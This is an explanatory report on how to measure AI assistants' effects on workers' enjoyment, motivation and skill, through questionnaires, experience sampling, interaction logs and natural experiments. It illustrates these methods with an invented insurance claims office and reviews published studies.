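Physical measurements can't yet replace asking people. In *Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI*, Russell, Shah and colleagues (2025) recorded blood flow at the front of the brain, heart rate and skin conductance while 20 people worked in Microsoft Word with and without Copilot, its AI assistant. Copilot made no detectable difference to any of these measures, although participants reported a lower workload and a better experience on most tasks. Each measure had usable recordings from only 14 people, so the study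 could have missed a small physical effect.

### What to ask about

The office could ask assessors how far they agree with any of the statements below, which are invented.

| Topic | Statement | How it can differ from enjoyment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enjoyment | "I enjoyed deciding today's claims" | – |
| Interest | "Today's claims held my attention" | A harrowing injury claim can absorb someone without pleasing them |
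| Boredom | "The work dragged today" | A quiet day can be both pleasant and dull |
| Sense of control | "Today's decisions were mine" | A person can control every decision and dislike making them |
| Effort | "I worked hard on today's claims" | Hard work may be the best part of the day or the worst |
| Satisfaction with the tool | "I am satisfied with the AI assistant" | A good tool can shorten work that stays dull |
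| Satisfaction with the job | "I am satisfied with my job" | Pay, hours and colleagues count too |

People can be satisfied with AI tools without finding their work more fulfilling. Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026), in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, questioned 22 developers at the software company SAP. Sixteen were satisfied or very satisfied with generative AI tools, and none were dissatisfied. But on a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement with "AI makes me feel more fulfilled in my work" was only 2.91, and ten of the 22 disagreed. They agreed much more strongly that AI helps with monotonous tasks (4.50) and makes them more productive (4.32). Someone can be glad to hand over tedious work without finding the rest of the job any more fulfilling. The sample of 22 volunteers is small, but each of them answered both questions, so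 the gap can't come from asking different people about satisfaction and fulfilment.

Many surveys ask only about satisfaction with the tool. *Evolving with AI* (2026) found that 71% of the developers surveyed were satisfied with AI coding tools and 11.3% were dissatisfied, but it warns that such totals may hide differences between parts of the work. A result like this helps a manager decide whether to renew a licence, but it provides little evidence about whether developers enjoy their work.

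A badly worded question can also combine two topics. *Evolution of University Students' AI Dependency and Creativity* defines "intrinsic motivation in AI use" as a mixture of interest in the technology and in the learning task. A student who likes chatbots but dislikes the coursework could therefore score the same as a student with the opposite tastes. Naming the task in every question ("deciding claims", not "working with the AI") avoids most of this problem.

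It also helps to ask about parts of the job separately. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) describes a survey of 481 programmers by Sergeyuk and colleagues. The programmers most wanted to hand over the tasks they enjoyed least, writing tests and documents, and were least willing to hand over the one they enjoyed most, building new features. So an assistant that writes the letters to claimants and one that decides the claims could have opposite effects on enjoyment, even if both save the same amount of time.

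### A single question

The quickest method is to ask people to rate their agreement with a single statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Answering takes a few seconds, so the method suits very large surveys. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports that 2,989 engineers at one company answered a question about their satisfaction with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, as part of a broader survey. But the engineers decided whether the question was relevant to them, so those who had given up on Copilot may have skipped it.

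Russell and colleagues also measured enjoyment with one question. Their participants, aged 18 to 25, did four kinds of task, each once with Copilot and once without. After each task they rated their overall experience from 0 (terrible) to 10 (amazing). The table shows the average change in this rating when people had Copilot, and the change in a workload score explained below.

| Task | Experience rating | Workload score | Quality of the work |
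| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading comprehension | +2.25 | −5.46 | Better |
| Writing a poem | +1.80 | −5.80 | No clear change |
| Planning an event | +1.35 | −3.66 | Better |
| Reflecting on a favourite film or album | −0.55 | −0.17 | No clear change |

Each change in the experience rating has a 95% margin of error of about ±1.2 points. The benefits for reading and poetry are therefore fairly convincing, while the change for personal reflection could be zero. The event planning result is borderline. It is significant on its own (p = 0.033) but wouldn't be after a strict correction for testing four tasks, and a chart caption in the paper describes it as no change.

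People liked writing poems more with Copilot, although their poems got no better. Russell and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the participants weren't used to writing poems, and they warn against applying the finding to experienced writers. One participant wrote that Copilot was helpful but made the task "quite boring". Someone who feels that way could still rate the overall experience highly out of relief at finishing quickly, so a high rating doesn't necessarily mean that they enjoyed the task.

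### The Intrinsic Motivation Inventory

The Intrinsic Motivation Inventory is a longer questionnaire that researchers often use to study self-determination theory's claims about motivation. People rate statements about an activity they have just done. The version in *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) has separate scales for interest and enjoyment, perceived competence, effort and importance, and pressure and tension. Only the interest and enjoyment scale directly measures intrinsic motivation. The other three measure things the theory links to it.

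The enjoyment score is the average of an assessor's ratings, after reversing the ratings of negative statements. Suppose an assessor gives 4 out of 5 to "I enjoyed deciding these claims", 5 to "These claims held my attention" and 2 to "Deciding these claims was boring" (invented statements in the inventory's style). The office reverses the last rating by subtracting it from 6, then averages 4, 5 and 4 to get 4.3. It should score the four scales separately, because a total that added enjoyment to tension would not be meaningful.

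Fan and colleagues gave the inventory to 117 university students after a writing task. The students had two hours to read some material and write an essay in English, their second language. They then had an hour to revise it, and were randomly assigned to do so with ChatGPT, a human writing expert, a set of automated checklist tools or no extra help. The ChatGPT group improved their essays by about two points more than each of the other groups. But the groups didn't differ significantly in enjoyment, in how much they learned about the topic, or on a test of applying that knowledge to a new field.

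Average enjoyment was 3.29 with no help, 3.51 with ChatGPT, 3.59 with the expert and 3.60 with the checklist (p = 0.36). These results don't show that ChatGPT leaves enjoyment unchanged. A rough calculation from the group averages and spreads puts the effect of ChatGPT at +0.22 points compared with no help, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to +0.55. That interval includes the gap of 0.4 between answers and no AI in the invented office. The students also worked without ChatGPT for the first two of the three hours, which would have diluted any effect if their ratings covered the whole task.

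With 100 assessors in each group and a similar spread of scores, the margin would be about 0.2 points. The office could then conclude that AI answers made the work more enjoyable than working without AI. It couldn't conclude the same about AI explanations, because the gap there is only 0.1 points.

The case for several statements is that they cancel out some of the noise in each. Fan and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94 for the enjoyment scale. Alpha measures how consistently the statements in a scale rank people, and its usual maximum is 1. For *k* equally good statements, alpha depends on the reliability *r* of a single one:

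α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With seven statements and an alpha of 0.94, *r* is about 0.69. If an office used one statement instead of seven, it would need about 36% more people to compare groups with the same precision (0.94 ÷ 0.69 = 1.36). Using one statement is often worthwhile, because a short survey is easier to repeat and fewer people abandon it. The full scale is worth the extra minute when the office wants to follow individual assessors or has few of them. A high alpha doesn't prove that the scale measures enjoyment, though, because answers to the seven statements could correlate if they all reflected relief at being finished.

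### Workload

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures how demanding a task felt. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. The last rating runs from perfect to failure, so a higher number means a heavier load on every scale. If an assessor's ratings on a 20-point scale are 14, 2, 12, 13, 7 and 6, the workload score is their average, 9. The original procedure gives more weight to the ratings that mattered most for the task, but Russell and colleagues used the plain average.

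The questionnaire is quick enough to repeat, and the SAP developers filled it in after every task in their controlled sessions. But it doesn't measure enjoyment. In the Word experiment, workload fell on the same three tasks where the experience rating rose, though this needn't happen elsewhere. A lower score could mean that assessors are less frustrated, or that they no longer have to think, which might make the work dull and deprive them of practice. An office that uses the index should therefore look at the six ratings separately, especially mental demand and frustration.

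### Questions during the day

In experience sampling, people answer very short questions several times a day, often at random times on a phone. An assessor might get a message at 10:40 asking what they are doing, whether they are using the AI, and how much they are enjoying it from 1 to 5. The office averages each person's answers separately for work with and without the AI, then averages across people so that an assessor who answers every message doesn't count for more than one who misses half.

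The main advantage of asking people repeatedly as they work is that they don't have to remember much. An assessor who rates the whole week on Friday may have forgotten Monday and be thinking mostly of that morning's angry phone call. Repeated answers also make the estimate more precise. Suppose that assessors' typical enjoyment varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and that each person's enjoyment varies from moment to moment with a standard deviation of 1 point. With 100 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference between groups is 0.34 points with one answer per person and 0.20 points with 20. As with a skill test, going beyond 20 would hardly improve precision.

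But the messages break people's concentration, and people probably ignore them when they are most absorbed or most harassed. A log that people fill in at the end of each task is less intrusive. For three ordinary working days, the SAP developers noted the start and end of each task, rated its mental load and their own productivity, and recorded whether they had used AI and whether it helped. They logged 445 tasks, or about seven per person per day. The log had no rating for enjoyment, but an office could easily add one.

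Such a log can't by itself show that AI makes work more or less enjoyable, because the developers chose when to use AI and may have given it the boring tasks. Switching the AI off on randomly chosen half-days would allow a fairer comparison. Keeping a log may also change how people work. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues report that taking part made developers more aware of how they used AI and more deliberate about it. The office should therefore ask all three groups the same questions, including the group without AI.

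### Memory and novelty

In many surveys, professionals recall their work over a longer period. Mali and colleagues asked people to rate 26 statements about programming, once for work with AI and once for work without. The 48 people in the analysis, 33 of them software engineers, reported less deep focus with AI (3.02 out of 5, against 4.25 without) and less control over the design of their code (3.38 against 4.54). Their ratings for writing, refactoring and fixing code hardly differed. This suggests that AI can change how a job feels even when people report doing much the same core tasks.

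Memory or the design of the questionnaire may partly explain the differences. Most of these people had used AI for one to two years, so some may have remembered their earlier work as more enjoyable than it was. They also gave the two ratings side by side, which encourages people to contrast them. Asking people to imagine working with AI is probably less reliable than asking them to remember working without it. Nine other respondents, who had never programmed with AI, expected to write far fewer large blocks of original code with it (a drop of 1.67 points), while people who did use AI reported almost no change (+0.08). The nine may have avoided AI because they disliked it, but a survey taken before an office introduces an assistant would also rely on what people imagine.

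Mali and colleagues reversed the scores for negative statements and found that people with at least five years of programming experience rated work with AI 0.64 points lower on average than work without it. The drop was only 0.10 for people with less experience. The less experienced group had just 14 people, eight of them students, and the researchers describe this comparison as exploratory. Still, an office has reason to report results for experienced and new staff separately, because experienced staff can miss a way of working that new staff have never known.

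Novelty can push ratings the other way. *Differentiated Empowerment and Boundary Effects of AI-Assisted Music Learning* reviews studies in which learners often began with surprise, excitement and enjoyment, which gradually settled into a steadier willingness to take part. Professional developers' views may also change over time. Mali and colleagues describe two surveys by Vella and Blincoe, six months apart. In both, 84% of engineers said AI had made them more productive. But among those who answered both surveys, the share who said AI had worsened their mental load, their absorption in the work or the feedback they got rose from 14% to 27%. In the average ratings, however, the only significant change was an improvement in feedback. An office that asks only in the first week will mostly measure first impressions. Asking in weeks 1, 6 and 12 would show whether enjoyment lasts.

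### Assisted work and the next task

Enjoying AI-assisted work at the time, enjoying it in retrospect, and enjoying the next task without AI are different outcomes. A claims assessor might like getting answers from AI all morning, feel at lunch that they had achieved little, and find working on a claim without AI that afternoon unbearably slow.

In a study published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and three colleagues examined the move from assisted to unassisted work through four experiments with more than 3,500 people. (This study is separate from the logic-puzzle experiment by Wu, Belem and colleagues.) Participants did ordinary office tasks such as writing an email, a Facebook post or a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second alone, while others did both alone (Braun, 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*).

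In an article republished as the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research* (2025), the researchers report that when people went from working with AI to working alone, their intrinsic motivation fell by 11% on average and their boredom rose by 20%. Both stayed fairly steady among people who worked alone throughout. Sense of control, however, was lower while people used AI and recovered when they worked alone. An office's view of the return to solo work would therefore depend on whether it asked about control, which improved, or boredom, which got worse.

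The averages don't show how motivated the people without AI were. Suppose motivation is scored from 1 to 7, and people who used AI averaged 5.0 on the first task and 4.45 on the second, a fall of 11%. The people without AI could have stayed steady at either of two levels.

| Invented motivation scores | First task | Second task, alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI on the first task | 5.0 | 4.45 |
| No AI, possibility A | 5.0 | 5.0 |
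| No AI, possibility B | 4.45 | 4.45 |

In possibility A, using AI made the next task less motivating. In possibility B, AI made the first task more motivating without making the second less so. The drop in motivation from the first task to the second is the same in both cases, but a manager should worry only about possibility A. To tell them apart, the manager has to compare the two groups on the second task, as with the skilling effect.

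The researchers lean towards the view that using AI does harm. In their explanation, AI takes over the most demanding parts of a task, which are often what make it stimulating, and people notice the contrast when they return to working alone. For the assisted work itself, *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns that a passive role in early creative tasks can lower both people's satisfaction and the quality of the work, and that stronger writers may lose more.

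The percentages also need care, because a questionnaire has no natural zero. If the same answers were scored from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the drop above would be from 4.0 to 3.45, or 14% instead of 11%. Changes in scale points or standard deviations are easier to compare across studies.

As a remedy, the American Association for Physician Leadership article recommends alternating assisted and independent work, for instance by starting the day with demanding solo tasks and using AI later. With that order, people would switch from AI to solo work only overnight. The invented office could test the advice by randomising which half of the day people work with AI and asking how much they enjoyed each half.

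### Whether people think they learned

Perceived learning is a person's estimate of how much they have learned. It belongs in a questionnaire because it may affect whether someone asks for training or feels ready to work alone. But it is separate from enjoyment, and it can differ from tested skill, just as the feeling of competence can. Fan and colleagues cite an experiment by Urban and colleagues in which ChatGPT made a task seem easier and people put in less effort. Those who found ChatGPT more useful also tended to judge their learning less accurately.

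Developers' estimates of their own speed show that such errors can be overestimates or underestimates. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites a trial in which experienced open-source developers believed AI had sped them up, although they took 19% longer with it. In a trial by Peng and colleagues, which Brandebusemeyer and colleagues describe, developers with GitHub Copilot were 55.8% faster but underestimated their gain. These results concern speed rather than learning, but they suggest that subtracting a fixed amount for overconfidence is not a sound way to correct self-reports.

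People don't always feel more capable when AI improves their work. Fan and colleagues' ChatGPT group improved their essays most but rated their own competence at 2.77 out of 5, almost the same as the group with no help (2.78). *From Delegation to Action Approval* also mentions guilt and self-doubt among some developers who relied on AI.

The best way to check perceived learning is to ask people to predict their results on a test and compare the predictions with their actual results. Before the final test without AI, each assessor in the invented office could estimate how many of the 20 cases they will get right.

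| Invented figures | Predicted score | Actual score | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI answers plus explanations | 14.0 | 11.6 | +2.4 |
| AI explanations only | 13.0 | 13.6 | −0.6 |

People's predictions suggest they learned more from answers, but their test scores were higher with explanations. The office should also check how far off each person's prediction was, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. If two assessors predict 16 and 8 and both score 12, their average error is zero, but the first may take on claims they can't handle while the second may keep asking for help they don't need.

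## Estimating skill and enjoyment from interaction logs

An interaction log collects data while assessors work, so it doesn't take them away from their claims as tests and questionnaires do. In the invented claims office, the log might show that an assessor opened a flood claim at 10:02, asked for the AI's answer at 10:03, got the recommendation "refuse" and entered "refuse" at 10:04. At 41 requests each per day, the 100 assessors who can ask for answers would make about 246,000 requests in 12 weeks.

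The office can use these records to work out how often assessors ask for help, how long they think before asking and how often they follow the AI. Once senior staff have ruled on a claim, it can also work out accuracy. But the log would look the same whether the assessor with the flood claim had decided to refuse it before asking the AI or had copied the answer without reading the claim. The log doesn't record what the assessor would have decided alone or whether the work was interesting.

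### Using skill and forming it

Fan calls the missing information about skill a "stock–formation gap". People are in the stock state when they already have most of the ability a task needs and use AI to apply it. They are in the formation state when they are still acquiring that ability. The same person can be in different states for different tasks. For example, an assessor with ten years of experience in car claims uses existing skill on those, but forms new skill on pet claims when the office starts selling pet insurance.

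Usage data mostly show people applying skill. The Anthropic Economic Index, which draws on more than four million conversations with an AI assistant, classifies about 57% of use as augmentation (the person works with the AI) and 43% as automation (the AI does the task). These categories don't measure whether users improved their skills. A conversation classified as augmentation could come from an expert polishing a contract or a trainee learning what a contract is.

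Fan also combined the index with the education requirements of 670 US occupations. Average exposure to AI was 12–13% in occupations that require at least a bachelor's degree and below 1% in those that require little preparation. As Fan acknowledges, this supports a fairly weak claim because it compares occupations, not people. A law firm's AI use, for example, includes its trainees' use. Coursework accounts for about one in eight conversations on a major assistant, so the data include learners, but not what those students could later do alone.

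As a remedy, Fan proposes linking logs to independent tests. Students who consent would use a general-purpose assistant in their ordinary coursework, and researchers would classify each turn of a conversation by topic and by who did the planning, writing, monitoring, checking and correcting. The students would take a test beforehand, then further tests without AI on the same topics, some immediately, some after a delay and some with new kinds of problem. Fan suggests planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, compared with about 0.4 in trials, because errors in classification and differences in use would weaken the relationship. Halving an effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it, so the study would need thousands of students, and an office with 300 assessors couldn't run a study of that size alone.

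Two failed pilots influenced this design. In one, Fan tried to classify 2,644 descriptions of work tasks by their leading verbs. Two people who read a sample of 100 agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but only moderately with the verb rule (0.49). Counting every message that begins with "explain" as an attempt to learn would be a similar rule. The other pilot used 181 students' chats and course grades. Students did much better on assignments with AI than on supervised exams without it, but the assignments and exams also differed in format, stakes and timing, so the gap couldn't be attributed to AI.

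Even a well-designed link would not solve the problem of self-selection, since people who ask for hints may differ from people who ask for answers. Fan therefore also wants a randomised experiment, using the linked data to check how far its results hold in ordinary use.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Tutoring software has measured learning from logs for decades, and Fan takes the idea from there. One standard method is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed in the 1990s. It estimates the probability that a person has a particular skill and updates that estimate after each answer. It needs four numbers, shown here with invented values for an assessor learning to spot flood claims that a policy excludes.

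- The prior, 0.4, is the probability that the assessor already has the skill.
- The slip rate, 0.1, is the chance that someone with the skill gets a case wrong.
- The guess rate, 0.2, is the chance that someone without the skill gets it right.
- The learning rate, 0.15, is the chance that someone without the skill acquires it from one case.

Suppose the assessor gets a case right. Skilled people do so 90% of the time and unskilled people 20% of the time, so the probability of skill becomes

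(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75

The assessor may also have learned something from the case, so the method adds 15% of the remaining 0.25, which brings the estimate to 0.79. A second correct answer would raise it to 0.95, at which point a tutoring program might move on to another skill.

Now suppose the AI raises an unskilled assessor's chance of being right to 0.9, the same as a skilled assessor's. The calculation becomes 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.54) = 0.4, which was the probability of skill before the answer was seen. Neither a correct answer nor a wrong one now provides any evidence of skill.

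| Chance that an unskilled person is right | Estimate after a correct answer | After the learning step | Estimate after a wrong answer | After the learning step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

In the bottom row, the estimate still rises to 0.49 because the method assumes that every case brings a 15% chance of learning. After ten such cases it would reach 0.88, whatever the assessor had answered. The whole increase comes from assuming the learning that the office is trying to measure. A lower learning rate for assisted cases might be more realistic, but the office would need tests without AI to choose it.

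Ignoring the AI is worse, because a program that kept the guess rate at 0.2 would estimate a 95% chance that an assessor has the skill after two copied answers. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) warn of this kind of error on adaptive learning platforms, which choose each student's next problem from an estimate of what the student has mastered. ALEKS, the mathematics platform they studied, uses a different model from Bayesian knowledge tracing, but it also relies on answers reflecting the student's own thinking.

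The office could avoid some of the error by having assessors enter a provisional decision before they see the AI's answer, and tracing only those decisions. Claims on which assessors never asked for help are less reliable evidence, because assessors probably pick easy ones to do alone, which an unskilled person would often get right too. Claims they handled when the AI was unavailable for a reason they didn't choose are better evidence.

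### Outages in customer support

System failures create such occasions. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents during the staggered introduction of an assistant that suggested replies. The assistant raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 15% on average. It occasionally failed for between a few minutes and a few hours. In September 2020, for instance, an engineer's load test crashed the system, and the share of chats without suggestions rose from its usual 30–40% to almost 100%.

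An outage has some advantages over a scheduled test. Agents can't prepare for it, and they are dealing with real customers. It may also affect only some of the people working at the time, for reasons that have little to do with their skill, such as whether they logged in after the crash or which server their computers used.

When the assistant was working, agents finished chats about 10–15% faster than before they had it, and during outages they were 15–25% faster. Agents who had used it for only one month were hardly faster during outages, but those who had used it for three months were faster. These gains during outages appeared among agents who had followed many of its suggestions in their first month, but not among those who had mostly ignored them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer that agents learned by trying the suggestions and seeing how customers reacted.

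This is encouraging evidence that AI can teach people on the job, but it is imprecise. The estimates suggest that agents saved more time when the assistant was off than when it was on, which would be odd. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and customers may have brought different problems during them. The records also didn't show whether each chat resolved the customer's problem, so the outage results cover only speed, and a short chat can be unhelpful. Agents who followed the suggestions chose to do so, and they may also have been more eager to learn in other ways.

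The claims office could use outages too, but one wouldn't be enough. If each assessor decided four claims during an outage, the 95% margin on the difference between two groups would be 7.3 points, under the same precision assumptions as the office's skill test. That is too wide to detect the 6-point loss of skill in the answers group. Five similar outages would provide 20 claims per assessor and cut the margin to 4.1 points. Senior staff would still have to mark the claims, and the office would have to check whether assessors had put the hard ones aside until the AI came back.

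### Proctored tests on a learning platform

Students also work without AI in supervised exams. Rismanchian and colleagues used ten years of ALEKS logs, covering 3.2 million attempts at mathematics problems. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require the student to read and manipulate a plot on the screen. ALEKS has no AI tutor, so any AI help came from outside the platform.

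Over the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change among fifth-graders. Results from a separate placement test for new college students suggest that greater efficiency doesn't explain the fall. Those students answered word problems faster only when unsupervised, and their speed relative to graph problems didn't change under supervision.

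Rismanchian and colleagues measured skill using the one in every 30 placement test questions that the software assigned at random. The software chose the other questions based on how well the student was doing, which would have complicated the comparison. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% under supervision and rose by 85% without it.

If students would otherwise have solved 60% of the word problems, a 25% fall in the odds of a correct answer means they now solve about 53%, and an 85% rise means about 74%. Anyone who looked only at the unsupervised answers would think students had improved a lot.

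The logs don't include AI use, so Rismanchian and colleagues had to infer it. They argue that the reversal between supervised and unsupervised tests is hard to explain any other way. The reversal is strong evidence that students used AI on the unsupervised tests, but weaker evidence that AI had already harmed their learning. Students might have become worse at word problems for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, and also used AI to cheat on the unsupervised tests. Scores on the two kinds of problem moved in parallel before ChatGPT, which counts against this explanation, but the data on those random questions start only in mid-2020.

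The estimate is also uncertain. It comes from 6,698 supervised answers, and the 95% interval runs from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds. The study times and the test results come from different sets of students, so they can't show that the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later failed. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

### Competitive programming

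In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) looked for skill in practice records, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where people practise programming problems and enter rated contests. The records didn't show who used AI, so Yao looked for signs of it in how people practised. Someone who submits AI-written code should solve more problems on the first attempt, make fewer attempts per solved problem and fewer quick corrections after a failure. Yao combined these three signs into one score, the "AI-prompt signature".

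Among users who hadn't reached the finals of two elite contests that ban AI, those whose signature was one standard deviation stronger tended to gain about 18 fewer rating points, a modest difference given that users gained 300 points on average. Among finalists, the signature had no clear relationship with rating gains.

Yao also looked at scores in the International Collegiate Programming Contest, one of the elite contests. Among finalists who entered rated competition after AI coding tools arrived, those whose practice had shifted more towards the signature tended to be in teams that solved more problems. Relative to the pattern among longer-standing competitors, a shift one standard deviation larger was associated with about 0.16 more problems solved per team. The average team solved 4.8.

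Yao's explanation is that the elite contests' qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, remove people who let AI do their practice for them, leaving those who use AI but still put in the effort. If so, the same change in a practice log can accompany slower learning in one group and faster learning in another, so an office couldn't apply a rule such as "fewer corrections means less learning" to all its staff.

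The evidence that the signature reflects AI use is mixed. Yao found that better programmers tended to have weaker signatures before AI tools arrived, so the signature isn't just a mark of skill. But people who started before the tools arrived had signatures much like those of people who started afterwards, when compared at the same stage of their careers. The difference between newer and long-established users was also largest on fairly hard problems and absent on the easiest ones, where AI should have been most useful. Yao accepts that a gradual change in how people practise could explain these findings as well as AI use could.

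Codeforces ratings are also an imperfect test of unassisted skill. The contests are unsupervised, and the site had no rule against using AI in them until September 2024 and doesn't enforce the rule it has now. The two elite finals are a much cleaner test. But the International Collegiate Programming Contest gives one score to a team of three, and the relationship among its newer entrants was only borderline significant on its own (p = 0.055). The International Olympiad in Informatics scores people individually, but Yao's estimate there was too imprecise to show whether the same pattern holds (p = 0.31).

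Dropout weakens the comparison further. Yao could measure the signature reliably only for people who kept practising, which excluded 43% of the elite contestants and 34% of the others and left a sample of 6,690. With the loosest activity requirement, a stronger signature was associated with smaller rating gains among the elite contestants too. The difference between the two groups may therefore partly reflect who kept using the site.

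### Colonoscopies without AI

Hospital records provide the most widely discussed evidence that professionals can lose skill after using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. In the three months before the centres introduced AI detection, the doctors found adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 colonoscopies done without the AI (22.4%).

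A fall of 6 percentage points matters to patients, and it remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI, so the 6 points are a raw change, not an estimate of the skilling effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that a general trend, a different mix of patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises the published objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor finds. The study didn't report withdrawal times (how long doctors spent examining the bowel as they drew the instrument out), so readers can't tell whether doctors were rushing. Two other outcomes, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths, didn't fall significantly. In Science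 Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

The differences between patients seem the most serious of these objections. The objection based on the two other outcomes is weaker, because a fall that isn't statistically significant may still be real, particularly for rarer growths. Margondai and colleagues add that an earlier randomised trial found no improvement in detection from the same kind of AI, so it is less clear that doctors would have come to depend on it. The study justifies checking for lost skill, but it can't establish how much skill doctors lose by using AI.

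### Focus, flow and satisfaction

Estimating enjoyment from logs is harder, because researchers can check the logs only against what people say about their experience.

*Using Logs Data to Identify When Software Engineers Experience Flow or Focused Work* (2023), a Google study by Brown and colleagues from before AI coding agents were common, tried to detect flow, a state of deep absorption in a task. The researchers used machine learning to find stretches of related actions in developers' logs, then compared these with diaries and surveys in which developers reported their focus or flow. The method could identify focused work, which includes flow, but it couldn't separate flow from other kinds of concentration. People can concentrate on work they dislike, as an assessor might when spending an hour looking for an arithmetic error.

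The office could check a similar detector against experience sampling, but would have to do so separately for work with and without AI. Suppose assessors without AI say they enjoyed 75% of the half-hours that the software marks as focused and 50% of the others. The mark is then somewhat informative about their enjoyment. If assessors with AI say they enjoyed 60% of both, the mark is uninformative for them, and more half-hours marked as focused after the AI arrives wouldn't mean that people were enjoying themselves more. AI can easily change the relationship in this way, because someone who gives a task to an AI agent and thinks about the result may leave a nearly empty log during the most absorbing part of the day.

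Chat messages contain more direct clues. Lin and colleagues, in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (2024), gave a language model examples of conversations that users had found satisfying or unsatisfying. The model extracted reasons for the users' reactions, summarised them as a scoring guide and used it to rate other conversations. For example, a conversation might score higher if the user thanks the assistant and lower if they repeat a question.

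Like a survey question about the tool, this approach measures satisfaction with the conversation rather than enjoyment of the work. An assessor who writes "perfect, thanks" may only be glad to finish a tedious claim, while one who argues with the assistant for ten messages may find the discussion very interesting. A thumbs-up is just as ambiguous, and it comes only from people who choose to click.

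Long sessions are also hard to interpret. An assessor may spend 50 minutes with the assistant because the claim is fascinating, because the assistant keeps misunderstanding it, or because the assessor went to lunch after ten minutes and left the session open. Return visits can indicate that people like a website they are free to ignore, but assessors return because it is their job.

### Pinterest's long-term reward

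Clicks are a weak measure, so developers often look at longer-term behaviour, but they may still end up measuring engagement. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, a website where people browse and save images, built a reward meant to capture long-term value to its users. Ideally, the team would have optimized for whether users come back and stay active. Return visits happen too late and too rarely to train a recommendation system easily, so the team looked for behaviour within a session that predicted return visits.

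They studied people who had used the site on no more than one day in each of the past two weeks. About 4% of these people then became regular users, active on at least three days in each of the following two weeks. Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict who would do so from their behaviour on a single day. It had moderate success, with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.70. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who became a regular user above one who didn't, so guessing gives 0.5.)

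Wang and colleagues found that the link between some signals and later use depended on how they measured the signals. When they compared people's activity with their own past levels, clicks were associated with more regular use later. When they adjusted for how many images people had seen, clicks were associated with less. These measures can differ because someone who usually sees 100 images and clicks on 10, but today clicks on 15 of 300, has clicked more than usual even though their click rate has halved from 10% to 5%. Saving images and exploring related ones in depth were associated with more regular use on both measures.

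The resulting reward adds up the value of useful actions that follow a recommendation, such as saving, downloading or taking a screenshot of an image. Later actions count for less, using a discount factor γ as in reinforcement learning. If each action is worth 1 point and γ is 0.9, a save at the first step and a download at the third give 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 points. The team also added negative rewards, for example when someone opens an image and abandons it within a second. In live tests, the new rewards increased engagement and measures of return use, and Pinterest has adopted them in several parts of its service.

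This is a better measure of engagement than counting clicks, and someone who saves a picture of a kitchen probably does like it. But each step of the argument is about people using the site more. Wang and colleagues report that deeper actions go with longer sessions, longer sessions with faster returns, and faster returns with retention, though they acknowledge that the link between long sessions and fast returns is only a correlation. Someone who finds the right kitchen, builds it and never needs the site again would count as a failure. They did not ask people at any step whether they were glad to have spent the time.

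The same reward would be particularly unsuitable for an assistant meant to build skill. An assessor who has learned to judge flood claims should need less help with them, so successful teaching would reduce use. Use would also fall if assessors strongly disliked the assistant, so a decline alone would not show that they had learned.

### Missing work, missing people and privacy

A log can also mislead because it leaves out what people do outside the logged system. In the invented office, an assessor in the group without AI could paste a claim into a chatbot on a phone. The log would record an unassisted decision, and the office would overestimate that assessor's skill. Asking people whether they used other tools helps only a little. Rismanchian and colleagues cite an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied using it.

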